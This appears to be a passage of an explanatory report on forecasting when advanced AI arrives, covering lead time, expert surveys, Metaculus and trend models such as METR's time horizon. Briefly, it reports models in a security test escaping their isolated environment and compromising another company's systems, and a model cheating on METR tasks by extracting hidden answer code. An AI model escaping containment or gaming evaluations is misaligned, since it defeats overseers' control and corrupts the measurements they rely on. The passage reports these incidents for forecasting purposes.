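# How long until advanced AI problems arrive, and how that lead time affects the odds of a good outcome

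## What lead time is and what forecasters count as a problem

AI forecasters try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability and what will follow. The field is small and fairly young. Its forecasts come from AI researchers who answer surveys, people who bet or compete on forecasting websites, and a handful of organisations that build mathematical models of AI progress. If AI systems are going to cause larger and harder problems than they do now, governments, companies and safety researchers want to know how long they have to prepare.

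Lead time is the time between now, or a first warning, and the arrival of a specified AI problem. Many people who work on AI risk believe that a longer lead time makes a good outcome more likely because it leaves more years for research and lawmaking. This belief is plausible, but it is separate from any forecast of dates and needs its own evidence.

### Three intervals

The simplest kind of lead time is the time from today until a problem arrives. If AI that can do all of AI research arrives at the end of 2033, the lead time in December 2026 is seven years. This interval can't be measured in advance because nobody knows when the problem will arrive.

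A different interval starts with the first warning and ends with serious harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls one version of it an "adaptation buffer". She discusses people who use AI to attack power grids or make pathogens. The first system with such an ability is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then drops fast. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Tests on the best current models therefore show what bad actors will soon have, and defenders can use the gap to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

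Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release, or forecasters can spot the dangerous ability sooner. Spotting it sooner gives more warning but doesn't delay the harm, which is a good reason to treat the time between warning and harm separately from the time between today and harm.

People also use "lead" to mean how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, which is more clearly called "competitive lead". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this with an index that combines many tests of ability. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. These figures don't show when any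 problem will arrive, since a country could be seven months ahead of its rival whether the danger is two years away or twenty.

However, a competitive lead can determine how much warning defenders get. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) treats each powerful new model as a sign that many similar ones are close behind. His example is o1, which OpenAI previewed only four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model and then spread at the recent average pace that Epoch AI reports, defenders would have about four months between the first demonstration and a version that anyone can download. They would have less time if the developer tested late, and more if an attacker also needed laboratory skill.

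### A ladder of problems

Lead time is the time until a particular problem arrives. "AI problems" covers many different ones, so it helps to rank them in a few levels.

Failures that have already happened are at the bottom of the range. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face (CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*). Because problems of this kind have already arrived, only the warning interval is left to study.

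The middle rung is AI that automates AI research. Such a system could be a problem even if it harms no one directly, because AI that does most of the research on its own successors could speed up every later stage of development, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. That would shorten the lead time for whatever comes next. Forecasts of when this will happen include *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), which puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. The two estimates are compatible, for reasons explained below.

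The top rung is systems whose work people can no longer check. An AI might design an experiment, write a million lines of code or recommend a policy, and no human could tell in a reasonable time whether the result was sound. This rung is the hardest to put a date on. The fastest recent progress that Redwood Research describes is on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, which is nearly the opposite kind of work. Toner, who argues for adapting as we go, is much less hopeful that it will be enough here, because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than people.

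*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) summarises interviews with five relatively optimistic researchers. One of them, Rohin Shah, thought that AI systems would probably fail in ways short of human extinction before they failed in ways that caused it, and that people would learn from the early failures. Bergal contrasts this with the view she attributes to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI risk. They tend to expect human-level AI to arrive quickly and perhaps suddenly, which could mean that some of the less severe failures never happen first. They also expect developers who hit a problem to patch around it and redeploy, so early warnings would do little good.

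### What forecasters put dates on

Nearly all published forecasts predict when AI systems will gain a particular capability. Their definitions of that capability differ more than the shared term "human-level AI" suggests. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and, separately, about the full automation of labour. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a series of narrower milestones, beginning with coding, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

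| Milestone | What must be true | Source of the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do most economically valuable work at human level or above, across many fields | Sarma and colleagues |
| HLMI | Machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than workers can | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | The same, for every occupation | Grace and colleagues |
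| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research and makes human researchers obsolete | AI Futures Project |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
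| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI beats the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional | AI Futures Project |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Sarma and colleagues |

Definitions of HLMI differ in how much they require. Sarma and colleagues list an older survey definition that requires only that AI be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues require AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine that could do a job counts even if nobody uses it. Wording also affects the answers a great deal. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, although the two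 events sound almost identical.

A capability can become feasible long before it is widely adopted. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes economies or security. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

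None of these milestones is itself a problem, except possibly the ones that automate AI research. A forecaster who uses the date of a capability to predict the date of a problem has to assume that the two arrive together, and that assumption can be wrong in several ways.

Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may precede AGI under any definition, which is why several AI companies tie their safety rules to specific abilities rather than general intelligence. Problems can also come late, or never, if a developer keeps the system in-house or its safeguards hold. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (failing to behave as its makers intended). For example, a terrorist could do harm with a perfectly obedient model.

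Less obviously, the problem may delay the capability. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, thinks that poor alignment and poor judgement in AI systems could be what holds up the Automated Coder. This fits the definition, since a company will not dismiss its engineers in favour of AI whose work it cannot trust. If Halstead is right, severe alignment problems might make this milestone arrive later, so it would be misleading to infer the date of one from the date of the other.

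### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented one. At the end of 2026, a forecaster gives these chances that some milestone will have arrived:

| By the end of | Chance of arrival |
| --- | --- |
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2033 | 50% |
| 2042 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |

The forecaster's median is 2033, meaning they think the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then. The probability that it arrives in 2033 itself is only about 8%, since the years 2031 to 2033 share 25 percentage points. The 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2070. For someone whose job is to be ready, the 10th percentile may well matter more than the median, because a one-in-ten chance that the milestone arrives within two years is hard to ignore.

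METR's date of about 2032 and Redwood Research's 30% by the end of 2028 are compatible, because a forecaster can put substantial probability on the next two years and still have a median some years later.

In the invented forecast, the median is five years after the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is 37 years after the median. Statisticians call this thin spread of late dates a long right tail. If 2033 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else, half of the original probability is gone. The new median is the old 75% mark, 2042, because that date splits the remaining probability in half. The median was seven years away in 2026, and after seven years of waiting it is nine years away. A forecaster whose dates keep receding may therefore have made no mistake, although a bad forecaster's dates would look the same.

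Real forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The AI Futures Project says this is partly because computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly later, so if the milestone does not come soon, the remaining probability is spread over more years. Uncertainty about how to build the model also contributes. One setting in the AI Futures Model governs whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can handle comes more easily than the last, and METR found that this setting could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Medians also shift with the news. Daniel Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

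Forecasts also differ in what they assume. An unconditional forecast is about what will actually happen, allowing for wars, recessions and new laws, while a conditional forecast is about what will happen if some assumption holds. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates assuming that science continues without major disruption. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project settled on forecasts that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. On that assumption, Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

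Leaving out the condition makes the lead time look shorter than the forecaster thinks it is. Suppose the invented table assumes that no government intervenes, but the forecaster sees a 20% chance that governments will hold the milestone back beyond 2033. The unconditional chance by the end of 2033 is then 80% of 50%, or 40%. The condition also matters because governments can choose to slow AI development. Lead time therefore depends partly on policy, and a forecast that assumes full speed leaves that choice out.

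### How long, and how much it matters

The two main questions on this subject are how long the lead time is and how much its length changes the odds of a good outcome.

A distribution over dates, like the one above, describes how long it might be until advanced AI problems arrive. We could show how that lead time affects the odds by plotting the chance of a good outcome against years of lead time. The chance might rise steadily, rise for the first few years and then level off, or hardly rise at all. For some kinds of delay, it might even fall.

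Two people could agree on every number in the invented table and still disagree about the curve. One thinks that AI safety mostly needs years of patient research, so arrival in 2042 would be far better than in 2028. The other thinks that researchers can learn little about dangerous systems until they have some to study, so most of those 14 years would go to waste. Better data on computing power or a larger survey of arrival dates would not narrow their disagreement. People who agree that each extra year is very valuable may also differ by decades on how many years there are.

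Beliefs about lead time affect what people choose to do. Sarma and colleagues report that in planning exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and with how much lead time they thought they had. This doesn't show whether the plans people make with more time work any better.

How gradually AI improves may be a better thing to measure than how many years it takes. When Shah explained his optimism to Bergal's team, he said that the "slow" progress he hoped for meant gradual progress, which could still happen quickly. AI twice as capable as a human would be followed by AI three times as capable, rather than ten thousand times. On his view, a milestone reached soon through steady progress could be safer than one reached decades later in a single jump.

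## Surveys of experts on when advanced AI will arrive

Since at least 2009, researchers have asked people who build or study AI when advanced AI will arrive, and the answers differ by decades. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from the questionnaires themselves.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025. The team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They first offered a $50 reward to a small group, saw that noticeably more people answered, and then offered it to everyone.

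Half of the respondents were given three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for an event to become that likely. The other half were given three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimated the probability that the event would happen by each one. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the averaged curve gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

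When the group ran nearly the same survey in the summer of 2022, the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2061 in 2016. The median then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 sample drew on six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two answered much like everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the jump.

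These answers are more than three years old. If opinion could move that far in little over a year, 2047 is a poor guide to what AI researchers think today. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, so the comparison is loose, and neither result shows when researchers expect advanced AI to arrive.

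### Two questions, 70 years apart

The 2023 median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every job too. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording doesn't support this, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption in both questions, although some may have considered it anyway.

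Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. First, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Second, the question on full automation came after respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of a job likely to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

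Another result from the survey weakly favours the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continues at its average pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the questions about HLMI and full automation as two ways of asking the same thing. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The same survey can therefore give a median of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He took the median of the individual curves instead of their average, which affects the result, and he has very little confidence in that choice. He also found that people have reported the HLMI result far more widely than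 the full automation result.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same people every month about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel, known as LEAP, began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute words most questions so that it can check the answers later.

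Surveying the same people twice makes it easier to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

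The institute asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system had to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
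- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

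It is easy to quote 2050 and forget the 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance doesn't reach 50% until somewhere around 2057. (This is approximate, since multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median expert's view.)

The institute's summary gives no AGI year for the public, but the public expected slower progress on a narrower question about when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts therefore expect about 20 years to pass between this milestone and AI that can do nearly all office work. That gap may be reasonable, because software is unusually easy to check and the AGI definition covers every other desk job as well.

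Wave 8 contains the panel's most recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The next two waves covered AI's dangers, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and its benefits, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Its users can revise their forecasts at any time, so its median forecasts reflect news sooner than a survey can. Two of its questions about when advanced AI will arrive get most of the attention.

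The easier milestone comes from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). As The Decoder describes it, a single system, rather than a collection of separate programs, must do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, from a picture and without explicit training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and be able to explain how it works.

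The harder milestone is "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, a single system must have robotic skills and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must also score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

Around the middle of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. Between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters had answered each question.

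These medians have moved both earlier and later. Grace and colleagues give the median for general AI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by early 2025. Around the end of October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, and in February 2026 it was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki. It then moved more than two years earlier within months. The 2023 median for weakly general AI was January 2026, which has already passed.

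### Why the methods disagree

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates but haven't converged. Market and model forecasts centre on the 2030s, while the median in the AI Impacts survey is 2047.

Differing definitions account for part of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that a lot would remain even if everyone used the same definition and had the same information. They observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Such people may disagree about whether current methods can reach AGI, or about how much AI will speed up its own development.

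Grace and colleagues add that forecasts from surveys and models in particular may differ because people who forecast by judgement reject a model's method, prefer different inputs or give more weight to recent progress. It is hard to tell which method works best because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few of the field's forecasts have come due.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not respond. If those who did were unusually excited or worried about AI, the medians could be badly skewed. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views. They found that most groups responded at similar rates and that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which is fairly reassuring about nonresponse bias.

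A survey's median forecast depends partly on who is invited. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. If the conferences from which the surveys recruit accepted more papers from researchers who studied in Asia, the median would probably move earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

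Profession seems to matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts on the questions from LEAP's first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

Selection is strongest outside surveys, where journalists and company heads decide which dates the public hears. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI that is broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Striking predictions make better news than a prediction of 2050, so a collection of quotations is weak evidence of what most experts believe.

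Forecasts from a representative sample may still be less accurate than those from an unrepresentative one. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders were only a little too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more.

### What they have in mind

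In the *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 prediction?"), asks how anyone will be able to score this a year from now. The prediction is 23 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, but without a definition, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from different expectations about AI and how much from different meanings of "AGI".

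A summary can also change a careful definition. A footnote to the institute's own account of Wave 8 describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, but the definition given to panelists used a lower threshold, the 90th-percentile professional.

Readers may take the Metaculus milestone to mean more than it does. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass every test for "general AI" and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers. The Metaculus date of November 2030 and the LEAP date of 2050 therefore refer to different events, and a person could reasonably believe both.

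### How the question is worded

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the definition stays the same. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents asked for dates gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities at given dates gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. The published median combines both sets of answers.

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The white paper originally treated the answers, incorrectly, as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and reported that the average expert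 saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this to an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote isn't necessarily giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning, and may well think victory is nearly certain.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives a numerical example for a closely related question, the chance that the panel as a whole picks "rapid". Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to pick it if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she had instead answered 23% to the question about the panel, then with the same conditional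 probabilities, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

We can't correct the 23% with a formula, because many panelists probably misread the question. The description was three and a half pages long and didn't end with a reminder of what they had to estimate. At least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question. The published average probably mixes panelists' own probabilities with their guesses about other people's votes, in an unknown proportion.

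By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the forecasts can be scored. It added that the report's main findings also rest on other evidence. titotal accepts these points as fair, but would ask for the plain probability first and then add a question that can be scored.

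The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Offering this as the low end may have raised everyone's expectations. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" leaves room for slower progress than the scenario describes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

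The AGI question in Wave 8 has a milder version of the same design, since it also depends on what the panel will say. Here the institute did ask for a probability, which makes the answers much easier to interpret. But 2050 is when the experts expect most of their colleagues to agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives if they argue about whether some system qualifies.

### What the medians are worth

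| Who answered | When | What they dated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), reanalysed by Adamczewski | October 2023 | Both of the above, combined | 2073 |
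| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | Weakly general AI: one system passes several tests that a college graduate would find easy | September 2027 |
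| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | General AI: one system passes a Turing test, robotics, exam and programming tests | November 2030 |

A survey's median forecast shows the middle of a group's opinion at the time of the survey, and repeated surveys by the same organisation show how that opinion is changing, but neither shows that the group is right. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 average has a smaller margin of error than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more. Averaging many guesses cancels out errors in different directions. But if most respondents are reacting to the same recent news or the same wording in the question, a larger sample only measures their shared error more precisely.

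A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On the occupations question, one large group thought full automation by 2100 was almost impossible and another thought it almost certain, so the median date describes the views of very few people. He recommends quoting at least two points on the probability curve instead of a single year. By the LEAP experts' forecasts, a government that aimed to be ready for AGI by 2050 would have about a one-in-five chance of being more than a decade late.

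## Models that extrapolate measured trends to a date

A forecaster can measure how fast something is growing and calculate when it will reach a level that matters, rather than survey opinions. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early attempt in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and then projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median was 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to 2040. The weakness of these "biological anchors" was that nobody could check whether a brain is a good guide to what an AI needs. Newer models start from what AI systems can already do.

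### METR's time horizon

METR scores the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays people with about five years' experience to attempt its software tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then try each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

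chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b controls how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI should succeed half the time. Requiring 80% success on the same curve gives a much shorter horizon.

The horizon measures task length by the time a person would need. People often take it to mean how long an AI can work alone, but AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon means a 50% success rate across two-hour tasks as a group, and the rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already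 knows the code would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an experienced engineer's full day of work.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
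| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

On that data, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

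The ranges in the table get very wide towards the bottom because only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. This problem gets worse as AI improves, since timing several people on a month-long task takes months of skilled labour. The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131.

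Cheating is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At the recent doubling rate, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

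METR's November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. AI systems did much worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The doubling time therefore describes work that a computer can check, and assuming that it holds for other work would be risky.

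### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Model is meant to derive a date from a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe its latest full version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August.

The model starts with projections of how much computing power and how many researchers the leading AI company will have. More computing power and better software both improve AI, so the model combines them into one quantity, "effective compute". Halving the computation needed to reach the same ability counts the same as doubling the number of chips. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

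The authors then have to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would take. They do this in three ways:

- **Time horizon.** They choose a horizon that would amount to full automation of coding and project METR's trend until it gets there. This was the only method in the original model.
- **Coding uplift.** They estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies today and how quickly that help is growing.
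- **Revenue.** They project the leading developer's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and guess what revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

The model runs separately with each method and then mixes the results. Each author chooses his own weights, and uplift gets the most weight. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but it's hard to say what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Revenue is easy to measure too, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

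The model's next stage, after coding is automated, concerns "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Better taste gets more progress out of the same computing power. This stage ends when AI has enough taste to replace the best human researchers, a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the last stage, these AI researchers improve their successors, which leads to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) and then to superintelligence.

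Running a model many times with different parameter values gives a spread of dates. Each author then adjusts the dates by judgement, so the published medians are partly opinion. Lifland, for example, moves his dates later to allow for mistakes he hasn't found in the model.

### The uplift calculation by hand

The AI Futures Project also offers a much simpler model of the uplift method, which needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is (uplift − 1). If it doubles at a constant rate, then

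wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

| Uplift now | Target | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
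| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 months | 4.25 | 59 months | July 2031 |

The target hardly matters, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, adds less than four months to the wait. Today's uplift matters more, mainly because the estimates are so far apart. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4. The doubling time matters most because the wait is directly proportional to it, whereas halving (uplift − 1) adds only one more doubling.

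The doubling time is also hard to estimate. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthen this to 3.5 months because the second survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. Both inputs are doubtful if staff can't judge their own uplift accurately.

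Why should (uplift − 1) grow exponentially at all? The simpler forecasting model that Thomas Kwa built for METR suggests a reason. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time. People are left with 1 − f of it, so work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times faster. Subtracting 1 leaves f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated work to work that people still do. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, which gives

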